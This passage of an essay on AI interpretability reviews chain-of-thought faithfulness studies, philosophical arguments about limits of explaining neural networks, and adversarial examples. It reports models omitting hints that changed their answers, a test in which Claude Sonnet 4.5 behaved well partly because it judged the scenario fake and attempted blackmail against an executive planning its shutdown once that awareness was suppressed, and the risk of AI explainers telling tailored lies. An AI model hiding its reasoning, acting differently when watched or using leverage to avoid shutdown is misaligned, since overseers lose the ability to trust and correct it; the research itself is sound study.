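That account came after the answer, but many newer models first write out their reasoning in a text called a chain of thought, which can help produce the answer. When Gurnee and colleagues suppressed much of J-space, Claude Sonnet 4.5 did much better on math problems if it wrote out the steps than if it answered directly. They think the written steps replaced some of the work the model would otherwise have done internally.

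Even so, a chain of thought can be misleading. Lindsey and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Haiku a problem whose last step was to multiply the cosine of 23,423 by 5. The model cannot compute that cosine directly, and the researchers told it that someone had already worked out the final answer as 4. The model wrote that the cosine was 0.8, which the graph shows it got by dividing 4 by 5. When the researchers suggested a different answer, the model's reasoning led to that one instead.

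In 2025, Anthropic researchers tested how often a model's chain of thought leaves out something that influenced its answer, without looking at activations. They gave models multiple-choice questions and added a hint, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favors a particular option. When a model changed its answer to the one in the hint, they checked whether its chain of thought mentioned the hint. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) reports that the rate of mentioning it was as low as 25 percent for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39 percent for DeepSeek-R1.

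Young ran a similar test on 12 models with publicly available weights, using 498 questions, six kinds of hints and 41,832 runs. When hints changed the answers, the models acknowledged the hints between 39.7 and 89.9 percent of the time, depending on the model. They acknowledged 53.9 percent of the hints that invited them to agree with the user, but only 35.5 percent of those that invited them to be consistent with an earlier answer.

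People who see only the final answer may learn even less. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) uses the same data to compare the chain of thought with the visible answer in 10,506 cases where a model gave the wrong answer that the hint suggested. The two texts diverged in 55.4 percent of these cases, and the rate for individual models ranged from 19.6 to 94.7 percent. The hint may not have influenced the answer in some of these cases, since a model can make the same mistake without one.

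Counting mentions is a rough test because, as *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) points out, a model may mention a hint only when it checks its answer at the end, without having relied on it. The paper mainly argues that a chain of thought can also be faithful without mentioning the hint. That is reasonable up to a point, because no explanation lists every cause, and a text may omit the hint but report the other steps correctly. But a hint that changed the model's answer made the difference, so Strevens's defense of idealization does not cover leaving it out.

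So a model's account of itself may correctly explain an output, but nobody can tell without testing it.

### Full or partial explanation

Researchers disagree about how much of a model to try to explain. Some want to reverse engineer the whole system, as Quirke and colleagues tried with their addition network. Others want to learn just enough for a particular purpose, such as catching a model that deceives its users.

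Lindsey and colleagues want to reverse engineer models, preferably with methods that assume as little as possible about what is inside. A researcher who already suspects that a model does something can often test this with simpler tools, but it is hard to think of the right hypothesis. Lindsey and colleagues say many of their findings surprised them, and they expect guessing correctly to become harder as models become more capable.

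But they also report that a faithful description of what the model does, even for a simple prompt, would be an overwhelmingly large graph. A complete description might be no easier to understand than the weights. This is a good argument for partial explanations, some of which have already been useful.

For example, Gurnee and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4.5 in a made-up scenario in which the model, working as an email assistant, learns that the executive who plans to shut it down that day is having an affair. The model did not attempt blackmail in any of 180 runs. But words such as "fake" and "fictional" appeared in J-space, and in 71 percent of runs the model's written reasoning described the situation as a test. When the researchers removed the patterns for these and similar words, that share fell to 3 percent, and the model attempted blackmail in 13 of 180 runs. It still refused in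 most runs, often on ethical grounds. The researchers were able to learn, without understanding the whole model, that its good behavior depended partly on signs that the situation was not real.

Partial methods are much less useful for showing that a model has no such problem. Gurnee and colleagues warn that a harmful behavior might become so automatic that it no longer passes through J-space, just as the model could continue a Spanish passage without using J-space. Lindsey and colleagues say that if their method found nothing wrong with a model, this would be only very modest evidence that the model was safe.

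How much explanation people need depends on what they want to establish. A regulator can change the birthplace in many applications to test whether a bank's system penalizes people born abroad. It is much harder to show that a powerful model will stay under control in untested situations. Lindsey and colleagues call the gaps in their understanding "unacceptably large" for that purpose.

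## Are there limits that better methods would not remove?

Some gaps in what researchers know about language models come from the limits of their tools. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, notes that most methods for tracing a computation explain how a model produced one particular word fragment. It is still hard to summarize the computation behind behavior that unfolds over many fragments. Better tools might close that gap, but several authors argue that large models would remain opaque in other ways no matter how good the tools became.

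### Too many parts to read

At one weight per second, a person would need about 33,000 years to read a model of 1.05 trillion weights. The argument from size turns this into a permanent limit:

1. To understand a system, a person has to take in every part that affects what it does.
2. A large model has more such parts than anyone can take in during a lifetime.
3. So nobody can understand a large model.

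Thousands of readers could share the work, but then none of them would have taken in the whole. The weak point is the first premise, which is false of most things people understand. A liter of air at room temperature contains more than 20 billion times as many molecules as this model has weights. Nobody tracks them, but a physicist who knows the temperature and pressure can still predict how the air will respond to being heated or squeezed.

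Having few parts doesn't guarantee understanding either. In January 2026, the nonprofit Alignment Research Center (ARC) published *AlgZoo*, a collection of networks with between 8 and 1,408 weights, trained on simple algorithmic tasks. A person could read every weight in the largest network in under 24 minutes. Yet the largest that ARC's researchers believe they more or less fully understand has 32 weights, and they do not think the field is close to fully understanding the rest.

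### Is a model like a gas?

Temperature and pressure describe a gas well enough to give good predictions, even though they leave out almost everything about its molecules. In *What does it mean to understand a neural network?*, Lillicrap and Kording (2019) doubt that brains have a similarly short description. Gas molecules are interchangeable and past events affect them only briefly, whereas each brain cell may be unique and carry traces of events as far back as the animal's birth. A trained network looks more like the brain, since training gave each weight its own value and swapping two of them would usually change what the network does.

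Lillicrap and Kording compare tic-tac-toe with Go. Three rules are enough to make a player unbeatable at tic-tac-toe. People have long tried to distill good Go play into books, with little success, because after any small number of rules the remaining ones still matter a great deal. Lillicrap and Kording expect systems that deal with the everyday world to resemble Go. For example, people know that balloons are made of rubber or foil, that clowns often hold them, and that a famous song has red ones, and no principle lets us derive these facts from one another.

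Lillicrap and Kording think people understand how a neural network is trained much better than they understand the trained network. Fewer than 100 lines of code can define a network that learns to recognize objects. The code, the training data and the random starting weights together determine the trained network, so they are another complete description of it, but the data make this description enormous. Engineers have also compressed trained image classifiers themselves to roughly 100,000 numbers. Someone could read those numbers in 28 hours but, as Lillicrap and Kording stress, would still not understand the classifier.

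People can still understand a system that contains many unrelated facts. A person can understand how a telephone directory works without learning the numbers in it. If a model stores its facts in a regular way and uses them by a few general procedures, people might understand the procedures and look up the facts. Nobody has found such a division between procedure and content for Go. For language models, the evidence so far is mixed. Claude 3.5 Haiku reached "Austin" from "Dallas" partly by a general two-step route and partly by what seems to be a memorized shortcut.

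Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026), in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, are more hopeful about the comparison with physics. They want a theory that predicts summary quantities, such as how a network's error falls as it grows. Some pieces of it already work. For example, engineers can find a good step size for training on a small network and then use it on a much larger one. But Simon and colleagues grant that such a theory would be too low-level to answer questions about meaning on its own. The gas law predicts the pressure in a can but not the path of one molecule. Similarly, a theory that predicts a model's overall error may not explain why a bank using that model refused a particular applicant.

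### What could guarantee a short description?

Rao (2025), in *The Limits of AI Explainability*, approaches the question mathematically. Rao measures the complexity K of a function by the length of the shortest program that computes it, and treats an explanation of a model f as a simpler function g that imitates it. The central theorem is:

If K(g) < K(f) − c, then f(x) ≠ g(x) for at least one input x.

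Here c is a constant that depends only on the kind of computer running the programs. The proof is that if g matched f on every input, the program for g would also compute f, so the shortest program for f could not be longer than that.

This is a rigorous version of Rudin's point that a stand-in must be wrong somewhere. It doesn't establish how often the stand-in differs from the original, which could be on half of all inputs or on one in a trillion. Rao also shows that an explanation restricted to some of the inputs can be much simpler than one for all of them. The limit depends on the length of the shortest program that gives the same answers as the network, not on the number of weights. The modular addition network has many thousands of weights, but a one-line program gives the same answers.

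Some functions do have no short description. Imagine a lamp with 20 switches, and suppose that someone tosses a coin for each of the 1,048,576 possible settings to decide whether the lamp is on. For almost every table produced this way, any explanation less than about a sixth as long as the table gets at least a quarter of the settings wrong. (Rao claims this even for explanations almost as long as the table, which cannot be right, because an explanation that lists nearly every row can only be wrong about the few it omits.)

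Trained networks differ from the coin-toss lamp because they do well on inputs that were not in their training data. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) argues from this that a network must have picked up some structure in the data, and that this structure makes a shorter description possible. But a description far shorter than a table of every case can still be far too long for a person to understand. The paper therefore only conjectures that people can find usable explanations, and calls this the "Principle of Explanatory Optimism".

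Training itself might favor simplicity. *Why AI works*, from the London Institute for Mathematical Sciences, argues that deep networks tend toward the simplest program that produces the right output. According to Simon and colleagues, many researchers believe something like this but have worked it out precisely only in very specific settings.

*Why We Care About Understanding* (2026) reports that any program that predicts text can also be used to compress it, and that more and more computer scientists equate understanding with compression. On that view, a good language model has found much of the structure behind its training text. People may still be unable to find a shorter version of the model, just as a well-compressed file is hard to compress again because its repetitions have already been removed.

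ARC's researchers have looked for a more general guarantee. The mathematician Timothy Gowers has suggested that apparently outrageous coincidences in mathematics have a reason behind them. For instance, 13 of the primes below 100 leave a remainder of 3 when divided by 4, and only 11 leave a remainder of 1. The imbalance continues, in a certain sense, among larger primes. Mathematicians can explain why informally, but their proof depends on unproven assumptions. ARC's *A computational no-coincidence principle* turns Gowers's idea into a precise conjecture about computation. If a network predicts text far better than one with random weights would, that is a similarly striking coincidence, so one would expect a reason for it.

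The conjecture is still open. In *Wide Neural Networks as a Baseline for the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture*, Dunbar and Aaronson (2025) study how it might apply to networks with random weights. Even a proof of the conjecture would guarantee only a reason that a computer could check, and that reason might be much too long for a person to follow. ARC has since adopted a more concrete goal, which its *Competing with sampling* describes as learning more about a network's outputs than one could by running it on random inputs.

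Nobody has shown whether large models have descriptions short enough for people to understand. Proving that they don't would be especially hard, because no general procedure can find the length of a function's shortest program. Researchers who fail to find a short description will usually be unable to tell whether none exists or they missed it.

### Yampolskiy's two impossibility claims

In *Unexplainability and Incomprehensibility of Artificial Intelligence*, the computer scientist Yampolskiy (2019) argues that advanced systems could not accurately explain some of their decisions, and that people could not follow some of the accurate explanations. He sets a very high standard, requiring explanations to be 100 percent accurate and people to understand them completely.

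Yampolskiy argues that an explanation has to be either useless or inaccurate. He imagines a network that uses a hundred facts about each mortgage applicant. An explanation that lists all hundred facts and every weight is just a copy of the network. If the explanation mentions only the two most important facts, it ignores the other 98, which also contributed.

He supports this with a counting argument. There are 1,024 strings of ten 0s and 1s but only 1,023 shorter strings, including the empty one, so no method can give every ten-digit string its own shorter code. Since a string of digits can encode any decision and the model that made it, he infers that some decisions have no shorter explanation that keeps all the information.

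The counting argument proves only that some strings resist compression. Yampolskiy does not show that the decisions of any present or future AI system are among them. He also treats omission as a kind of inaccuracy. In the invented loan example, "your debts were above 40 percent of your income" omits nearly everything about the network, yet it is true and tells Anna what would have changed the outcome. Omitting 98 facts misleads an applicant only if some of them affected her case.

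His claim about comprehension assumes that an ideal explanation proves the decision correct. A chess program could justify giving up its queen by showing that this forces checkmate in 12 moves. Proofs can be any length, so some explanations would be too long for anyone to check, just as mathematicians already have proofs that only machines have checked in full. This is plausible for some decisions, but even when one explanation is too long to check, there may be a shorter one that nobody has found.

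Yampolskiy also compares people with small children. Parents simplify the answer when a five-year-old asks where babies come from, and he expects a superintelligent system to have to do the same for adults. He may be right, but the comparison is not evidence of a permanent limit, since the five-year-old will probably understand the full answer at 15. Adults can also write things down, divide up a problem and spend years on it. Yampolskiy accepts that people could in theory follow the full explanations, given infinite time, so the limit is practical.

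His least convincing step uses Gödel's incompleteness theorem, by which some true statements about whole numbers have no proof in a given formal system. He pairs decisions with mathematical statements and explanations with proofs, then infers that some decisions have no explanation. He concedes that the pairing need not preserve what the decisions are about, which is a serious defect. A network's output for a given input is the result of a finite calculation, and repeating that calculation proves that the network gives that output. No actual decision of a network is therefore unprovable in this sense. People want an account that is shorter and more informative than the calculation, and Gödel's theorem does not concern such accounts.

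### Would a complete explanation be an expert system?

Cheng (2026), in *Why the Valuable Capabilities of LLMs Are Precisely the Unexplainable Ones*, argues from the history of AI. In the 1980s, engineers interviewed specialists such as doctors and turned what they said into lists of if-then rules, which a computer then followed. These expert systems worked in narrow fields, but they never became a general method. Cheng's argument is a proof by contradiction:

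1. Suppose that someone could fully explain a large language model.
2. Then a set of human-readable rules would describe what the model does on every input.
3. Such a set of rules would work as an expert system.
4. Expert systems are weaker than language models.
5. So the rules would not describe everything the model can do, which contradicts step 2.

Cheng concludes that the valuable abilities of language models are exactly the ones that rules cannot capture.

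The problem is in step 4. The historical record shows that the rules people wrote down from interviews, with the time and computers they had, did not produce anything as capable as a language model. To reach a contradiction, Cheng needs the much stronger claim that no possible set of rules could. That claim is false if there is no limit on the number of rules. As Yampolskiy points out, engineers could in principle convert any network into a huge tree of "if" statements. The tree would compute the same function as the network, so it would be just as capable. People could read every line of it without understanding the whole.

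Cheng comes close to granting this in a discussion of Cook Ding, a butcher in the ancient Chinese book *Zhuangzi*. The best cut depends on the blade, angle, joint and particular ox all at once, and an apprentice learns it only by long practice. Cheng says that a thick enough manual could cover every case in theory, but that no one could actually write it.

The argument can be repaired by replacing "human-readable" with "short enough for a person to understand as a whole". Step 4 then claims that no set of rules of that length could match a language model. The failure of expert systems and the example of Go are evidence for this claim. But the repaired argument is no longer a proof, and whether it is right depends on the same open question about short descriptions.

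Even if rules cannot capture everything a model can do, it does not follow that the valuable part and the unexplained part are the same. Claude 3.5 Haiku adds numbers by a method that nobody programmed, and researchers have partly explained it. Explanations also need not consist of if-then rules. A little trigonometry describes the modular addition network better than a list of cases does. Cheng replies that all human tools of thought, including formulas, are discrete, while networks work with continuous quantities. But people have used formulas to describe continuous motion since Newton, and networks run on digital computers, which store every number with a limited number of digits.

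### Rules and the use of words

Cook Ding's skill resembles the ordinary ability to use words. Most people recognize a cat at once but could not state a rule that separates all cats from everything else. When Plato defined man as a featherless biped, Diogenes is said to have produced a plucked rooster. *What Is It That You Don't Understand?* (Demichelis, 2024; translated into English by the author, 2026) uses this story to introduce an argument from the philosopher Ludwig Wittgenstein.

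Wittgenstein held that words get their meaning from "language games", the activities in which people use them, as when one builder calls out for a tool and another brings it. Even if a rule stated when to say "cat", people would still have to interpret it, and if each interpretation were a further rule, they would need another to apply that one, without end. Demichelis infers that no set of rules can completely state how people use a word. Networks learn words from examples too, so he thinks it hopeless to look for the rule by which a network calls one animal a cat and another a dog. People can describe usage from within language, but they cannot state from outside it what makes it work.

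Wittgenstein's regress concerns what makes a use of a word correct, but an engineer usually wants to know what caused an output. A causal explanation doesn't require the network to consult a rule, any more than planets consult Newton's laws. Fleisher's image classifier labeled huskies as wolves because of snow in the photographs, and researchers discovered this without first settling what "wolf" means. Demichelis also mentions the wolf case, but to illustrate how uncertain a word's reference is.

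His argument is stronger against the words researchers use in their explanations. He borrows an example from the philosopher W. V. O. Quine, in which a linguist hears a speaker of an unknown language say "gavagai" as a rabbit runs past. The word might mean the rabbit, its ears or an animal in that position. Interpretability researchers who label a feature "Texas" face a similar problem, because the passages that activate it may fit "Texas", "the American South" and "places with ranches" equally well. More passages and experiments can rule out some labels, but no finite number can rule out every alternative. The problem is worse if a network sorts things in ways people have no words for.

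This limit applies to stating things completely, which is different from understanding them. People understand one another's use of "cat" without a full statement of it because they take part in the same practice. Demichelis supports partial interpretations and thinks a liberal society owes them to people whom AI systems may harm. He rules out completely unambiguous explanations of the kind he finds in mathematics, but by that standard very little outside mathematics has an explanation.

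### Letting AI systems explain one another

Lillicrap and Kording mention the possibility that humans will never understand a trained network but a future AI system could. Such a system might read all 1.05 trillion weights, find patterns that people have missed and report them in plain language.

Cheng rejects every form of the idea that AI could fully explain AI systems. Cheng argues that a model cannot explain itself because Gödel's theorem prevents a complex system from fully describing itself. A larger model would need an explanation of its own, as would the system that provided it. Cheng also rejects relying on a team of people and AI systems, because neither can fully explain themselves.

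The appeal to Gödel also fails here. Gödel's theorem limits what a formal system can prove, but a system can still contain its own description. For example, many short programs print their own complete text.

The regress is more serious, and it already arises on a small scale in the stand-in networks that researchers use to find features. Software often writes the labels for those features. *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ladner and Althoff, 2026) found that replacing words in a sentence with synonyms could change most of the leading features. In one example, a request about growing a pathogen in a culture activated features about disease. After a slight change of wording, the leading features were about workplace culture. A safety auditor who relied on them would have let the request through. Some of these changes may come from the original model, which can also respond differently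 to a paraphrase, but an auditor who sees only the labels cannot tell which ones.

The regress depends on the premise that people must understand whatever produces an explanation before they can rely on it, which is too strong. Suppose a second AI system generates the explanation that the bank's network refuses anyone who was overdrawn for more than 60 days. The bank's staff can test this claim on altered applications, as they could with the analyst's rules, without knowing how the second system arrived at it. Checking an answer is often easier than finding it, and the staff can check this one against the original network, so they do not need a third system.

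Ladner and Althoff offer another way to stop the regress. They use a verification program to prove a limit on how far a stand-in can depart from the original model across a whole range of similar inputs. Their auditor would have to trust the verification program, whose method people understand, instead of the stand-in. So far this works only on small models and one layer at a time. It also doesn't check the features' labels, which can be misleading even when the stand-in closely matches the model's numbers.

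Both kinds of check work best on short, specific claims. A true claim can still leave out relevant factors, and a bank that tests the second system's claim about overdrafts learns nothing about factors the system omitted. Yampolskiy warns that an advanced system could tailor believable lies to the people who question it. Another explainer with an incentive to find mistakes might expose some of them, but two systems trained on similar data may miss the same mistakes.

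Simon and colleagues think the main advances will probably come from human scientists who work with AI. They also think people who want to oversee AI systems need a theory they can follow themselves, unless they trust the systems to police themselves. Such a theory matters most for claims about everything a model might do. For example, an AI explainer might report that a model will never deceive its users, and give an argument too long for anyone to read. People could test the model in thousands of situations, but not in every situation it will encounter. For the rest, they would have to trust the explainer or have some other way to check its argument.

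## Do AI systems use concepts that people lack?

An AI explainer that reports in plain language can use only the words people have, and researchers who label features have the same limit. They could label a feature "Texas" because they already had the concept of Texas. If a network sorted its inputs by something nobody has a concept for, researchers would have no label for it, and they might not find one even after a lifetime of reading the network's weights.

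### Fazi's argument from incommensurability

In *Beyond Human* (2021), the philosopher M. Beatrice Fazi thinks that deep learning, the training of networks with many layers, ordinarily produces concepts that people lack. These networks abstract from their data, keeping some details and dropping others so that they can treat many cases alike. In her view, they do this in ways that do not depend on how people represent things. If she is right, networks are hard to explain partly because of their size and partly because their abstractions are incommensurable with people's, meaning that the two have no common measure.

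One of her examples is AlphaGo Zero, a Go program that the company DeepMind presented in 2017. Its predecessor, AlphaGo, had learned from millions of moves by past players. AlphaGo Zero started with random moves and learned only by playing against itself, and within days it played better than any person. DeepMind described it as "no longer constrained by the limits of human knowledge". Fazi finds DeepMind's word "superhuman" misleading and prefers "non-human", because the program won by playing differently from people.

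Her other, more mundane example is a network trained on thousands of scanned handwritten zeros. A person recognizes a zero as something like an upright oval, while the network picks out patterns of lighter and darker dots, which it handles as tables of numbers. Fazi says no programmer would or could have thought of these patterns.

In Greek mathematics, two lengths are "incommensurable" if no unit fits a whole number of times into both, as with the side and diagonal of a square. In 1962 the philosophers Thomas Kuhn and Paul Feyerabend applied the word to successive scientific theories. Astronomers before Copernicus counted the Sun and the Moon among the planets but not the Earth, so their word for "planet" has no exact equivalent today. Kuhn insisted that modern readers who cannot translate the old word can still learn what it meant, which he called interpretation.

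Fazi uses this distinction to criticize much of explainable AI. She discusses a program at DARPA, the American military research agency, that aims to explain the workings of networks to users. She thinks such projects assume that there is something to translate. Researchers may look inside a network and find nothing they can put into human terms, because no human representation was ever possible. She argues that people can share an abstraction only if they share some experience, and that people and machines share none. She concludes that comparison between the two is still possible but will always be partial.

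The example of the zero supports this less well than it seems to, because Fazi compares a person's description of what they see with the mechanism inside a network. Human vision also starts from lighter and darker points, and people can't observe by introspection how their brains turn these into an oval. A fair comparison would be between the brain's mechanism and the network's. At least one network, the modular addition network, also learned a familiar mechanism despite having no experience in common with people. It uses rotations around a circle, which mathematicians have understood for centuries.

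A better reason to expect unfamiliar concepts is that deep learning rewards a network for accuracy, whether or not people can put the patterns it uses into words. Any match with human concepts has to come from the data or the task. Fazi draws on the statistician Leo Breiman, who in 2001 contrasted traditional statisticians, who want to understand how nature links inputs to outcomes, with modelers who mainly want accurate predictions. Deep learning grew out of the modelers' approach.

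### Could anyone recognize a completely alien set of concepts?

In 1974 the philosopher Donald Davidson argued that the idea of a completely alien set of concepts makes no sense. *On the Very Idea of a (Synthetic) Conceptual Scheme*, by the media theorist Shane Denson, brings Davidson's argument into the debate about AI.

Davidson argued against the idea of a "conceptual scheme", a set of concepts through which a group of people organizes its experience. He proposed to identify schemes with languages, and to say that two languages express the same scheme if people can translate between them. A completely different scheme would then be a language that nobody could translate into ours, and Davidson asked how anyone could tell that it was a language.

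Suppose explorers meet strangers who make elaborate noises. To learn what the noises mean, the explorers need to know what the strangers believe, but they can find out what the strangers believe only by understanding what they say. Davidson proposed that the explorers assume the strangers are right about most ordinary things, such as whether it is raining, and match the noises to the facts. If this works, they have begun to translate. If it fails everywhere, they have no reason left to think that the noises express beliefs at all. Either way, they never discover a wholly untranslatable language.

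Translation can partly fail, but the failure is noticeable only when the two sides agree about much else. Even then, the explorers may be unable to tell whether the strangers have a different concept or just a different opinion. Davidson thought that scientists on either side of a revolution might be "only words apart".

Suppose a network sorts a thousand photographs of people into two groups, and nobody can find what the photographs in each group have in common. By Davidson's reasoning, nobody would be justified in saying that the network has a concept that people lack, because the groups may be arbitrary.

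But if the heaps predict which of the people will fall ill, and keep doing so for new photographs, then the network is responding to some real regularity, whether or not anyone can translate it. Davidson's argument concerns speakers and their beliefs, and it does not exclude evidence of this kind. The argument is also most convincing about whole conceptual schemes, and much less clearly rules out a single unfamiliar concept surrounded by others that people share.

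### Does a language model have a world of its own?

Denson was responding to Fazi's *The Computational Search for Unity* (2024), which is about language models. According to Fazi, a model combines its many internal representations into a fairly stable whole. It has no access to things outside it, but it has a dense web of relations among words. It can connect the English "sea" with the Italian "mare", though it has no childhood memories of summers by the Mediterranean. Fazi concludes that the model has built a world, but not the one people live in.

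Denson agrees that language models produce real language, but he denies that they have a separate world. His evidence includes hallucinations, which are plausible but false statements from a chatbot. When a chatbot cites a book that doesn't exist, people can recognize the mistake only because they take most of its output to be about the same books and authors they talk about.

Denson also discusses Wittgenstein's remark, "If a lion could talk, we wouldn't be able to understand it." On the usual reading, people understand one another because they share a form of life, meaning the activities and reactions in which words have their use, and a lion's life is too different from theirs. People read a language model's sentences without difficulty, even though it has no body and no life of any kind and so might be expected to be harder to understand than the lion. Denson argues that people serve,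 in effect, as the model's senses through its training text. Its writers had seen and touched the things they wrote about, and their beliefs shape the model's output as a whole, although no single belief passes through intact.

Fazi, in *A Transcendental Philosophy of Large Language Models*, replies that a hallucination is a mistake only for the people who read it. The model has continued a text with probable words, as it always does. People and models exchange tokens, the units of text that a model processes, but not necessarily meanings. She therefore distinguishes a human world, a machine world, and a shared one. She says that aliens who made contact with Earth would still approach us from their own world, even while both sides tried to build a common space.

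She also denies that her view makes reality relative to a conceptual scheme. Kuhn came to think that incommensurability affects only particular groups of related terms, not whole languages. Feyerabend thought people could overcome such difficulties through practice and immersion.

This reply avoids most of Davidson's argument, but it also makes the thesis more modest. It remains unclear how far a language model's internal organization differs from ours. On that question, her account of hallucinations omits that much of the text a model learns to predict is true, so facts about the world affect which continuations become probable. The swap of "Texas" for "California" features in Claude 3.5 Haiku also supports Denson, because it suggests that the model's features were related in much the same way as the states and their capitals.

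Denson's explanation does not cover AlphaGo Zero, which learned from no human text or games. If any of these systems resembles the lion, AlphaGo Zero does. But it plays on the same board and with the same stones as people, so observers can see what a move achieved, though they may be unable to say what in the position led AlphaGo Zero to play it.

### What makes an output mean something?

In *Making AI Intelligible*, Cappelen and Dever (2021) imagine a bank whose network classes an applicant called Lucie as high risk. They begin by asking what makes that output mean that she is a high risk.

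We can learn what an ordinary program's output means by reading its code. For example, a program may output "5009 is a prime number" after trying to divide 5009 by every whole number from 2 to 5008 and finding no divisor. Being prime means having no such divisor, so the program's steps explain its output. A neural network's weights don't provide this kind of explanation. Some people infer that the network's output means nothing, and others that it means something wildly alien.

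Cappelen and Dever think both groups are looking in the wrong place. They argue that meaning depends largely on things outside whatever has the meaning, just as a banknote's value depends on what people do with it and can't be discovered by examining its threads. Philosophers call this view externalism, and Saul Kripke gave a well-known version of it for names. A woman who knows only that Richard Feynman was a famous physicist can still talk about him, because a chain of speakers leads back from her to the people who named him as a baby.

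Kripke's account, as it stands, does not fit a network. The network never took part in a naming, and it has no intention to use "high risk" as its makers do. Cappelen and Dever regard these requirements as peculiarities of human life. They want to drop enough of them for the theory to fit other things, but not so many that it becomes too general to explain anything. They suggest that training plays the role for a network that naming plays for a person. On this view, the output is tied to high risk because people labeled past borrowers as high or low risk and a scoring rule rewarded the network for matching the labels.

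The details of the training can change the answer. Suppose the programmer wrongly labels three reliable borrowers as high risk. Does the output now mean "high risk", or "high risk or one of those three people"? The scoring rule raises a similar difficulty. Suppose the network gives a probability p that someone is a high risk, and the label is in fact "high risk". Two common rules, in simplified form, set these penalties:

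squared penalty = (1 − p)²

logarithmic penalty = −log₁₀ p

If p falls from 0.01 to 0.001, the squared penalty rises only from 0.980 to 0.998, while the logarithmic penalty rises from 2 to 3. Training with the logarithmic rule therefore does more to prevent extreme mistakes. Two networks trained on the same data with different rules might classify an unusual group, such as bitcoin speculators, differently. To decide what each output means, Cappelen and Dever would ask which interpretation gives the network's users the most knowledge. The answer depends partly on who applies for loans and what the bank does with the output.

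On this theory, most networks are less alien than their weights make them seem, because people supplied the labels or text they were trained on. The theory gives less guidance where nobody supplies a label. In another of Cappelen and Dever's examples, programmers stop telling a network which borrowers defaulted and score it only by the bank's overall finances. Profits rise, and the chief executive asks what the network looks for in an application. "Whatever improves our finances" would be a poor answer. If a human adviser gave it, the bank would suspect him of hiding his method, because it states his goal rather than the property he looks for. They accept that in such cases people may not know what the network's verdicts mean.

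They also focus on a network's final output and mostly leave its internal states for later work. Fazi could agree that the output for a scanned digit means "zero" and still hold that people lack the concepts the network used to produce it.

### States that do the work of concepts

Whether those internal states count as concepts depends on what a concept is. Boge uses a modest definition that does not require language. He takes concepts to be fairly stable but revisable representations that their owner can combine, and that explain how a person or an animal succeeds at certain tasks.

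By this standard, some animals have concepts. Suppose a dog treats a second dog sometimes as a hunting partner and sometimes as a threat, but always treats a third dog as a threat. The first dog seems to combine representations of individuals with representations of their roles. A parrot called Alex could say whether two objects were the same or different in color or shape, even when he had never seen the objects before.

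Boge hesitates to credit networks with concepts even in this modest sense, because they make mistakes that we wouldn't expect from a creature that had the concept. There is also little evidence that they are conscious, and he thinks consciousness sometimes contributes to what a concept does, as when someone draws conclusions about triangles by picturing one. He proposes that networks instead have "functional concept proxies". These are parts of a network that give it abilities similar to, or better than, those that concepts give people. They are only proxies because they fail in some circumstances.

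Clever Hans was a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was actually responding to unintended cues from his questioners. Computer scientists call it a Clever Hans problem when a network succeeds by a trick that fails elsewhere, like the image classifier that used snow to recognize wolves. Boge is more concerned with the opposite, which he calls the "Actually Smart Hans Problem". A network trained on an enormous, poorly understood set of data learns features that continue to work on new data but that people do not yet have concepts for. Because the network has only proxies for concepts, it probably could not communicate what it had learned.

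His worry assumes less than Fazi's thesis does, because it does not depend on machines having their own kind of thought, and the word "yet" allows that people may catch up. It also raises the testable question of whether the unfamiliar feature still works on data from a new source.

### Patterns that people do not see

A user could treat an output as evidence, as people treat a smoke alarm, without asking what it means. Cappelen and Dever answer that the user would still have to know what it is evidence of. They imagine a network that lights a lamp when it receives a photograph of a stop sign. They suspect that it responds instead to some complicated property of the photographs that no human could grasp. If so, new photographs might have that property without showing a stop sign, or the reverse.

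Those who think AI systems use concepts that people lack cite adversarial perturbations, which are small changes to an image that cause a network to misclassify it. Some of these changes are too slight for the human eye to detect. A photograph of a stop sign altered in this way still shows a stop sign, but apparently it no longer has the property that the network responds to.

In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (2019), Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues tested whether such failures are more than defects. They took small photographs of ten kinds of things, including cats, deer and trucks, and altered each one slightly so that a trained network would mistake it for another kind, chosen at random. They labeled each photograph with that wrong answer and trained a new network on the result. To a person, the new labels looked wrong, with cats labeled as trucks and trucks as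 deer. Yet the new network correctly classified about 63 percent of unaltered photographs, compared with the 10 percent expected from guessing.

In a stricter version, they labeled every kind of thing as the next kind on the list, so that all the cats became "deer". A network that learned from what people see in these pictures would then call ordinary cats deer. The new network still labeled about 44 percent of ordinary photographs correctly. The slight alterations must therefore contain patterns that also occur in ordinary photographs of deer but that people do not use to recognize deer.

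Later work qualified this result in two ways. Preetum Nakkiran showed in a published response the same year that some perturbations fool a network, but a new network trained on them learns nothing useful, so at least some are defects. People may also be slightly sensitive to such patterns. In *Subtle Adversarial Image Manipulations Influence Both Human and Machine Perception* (2023), Veerabadran and colleagues showed people pairs of slightly altered photographs and asked, for example, which looked more like a cat. People picked the photograph altered toward "cat" more often than chance.

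The experiments show that networks can use real regularities that people overlook. This is not enough to establish that the networks have concepts of those regularities, even by Boge's modest standard, because a pattern can help a network predict a label without combining with anything else the network represents.

### Do different networks end up with similar representations?

*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) proposes that networks with different designs and data represent things more similarly as they improve, because they all model the same reality. The name refers to Plato's idea of a single reality behind appearances.

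They measure likeness by comparing which things each network treats as similar. They give photographs to a vision network and the captions of the same photographs to a language model. For each photograph and its caption, they list the ten other pairs with the most similar activations in each network, then calculate the share that appears on both lists. Identical lists score 1.

Language models that were better at predicting text tended to match the vision networks more closely. But the highest score was only about 0.16, or fewer than two shared neighbors out of ten. Two unrelated networks would score about 0.01 with roughly a thousand items, so the agreement is well above chance. Huh and colleagues leave open whether the remaining gap is mostly noise or reflects major differences.

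In *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings*, Jha and colleagues (2025) tested a stronger version of the hypothesis on networks that convert passages of text into lists of numbers. They trained a program to translate one network's lists into another's without showing it any passage in both forms. In the best cases, the similarity between the program's translations and the second network's own lists reached 0.92, where 1 is the maximum.

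Translation between these text networks works, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that each network's concepts are unique to it. This is weaker evidence that networks share concepts with people, because translation may work because the networks learned from similar human writing. Networks can also rely on the same patterns that people overlook, since a perturbation designed to fool one image classifier often fools others too.

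### Unrecognized, unlearned or unlearnable

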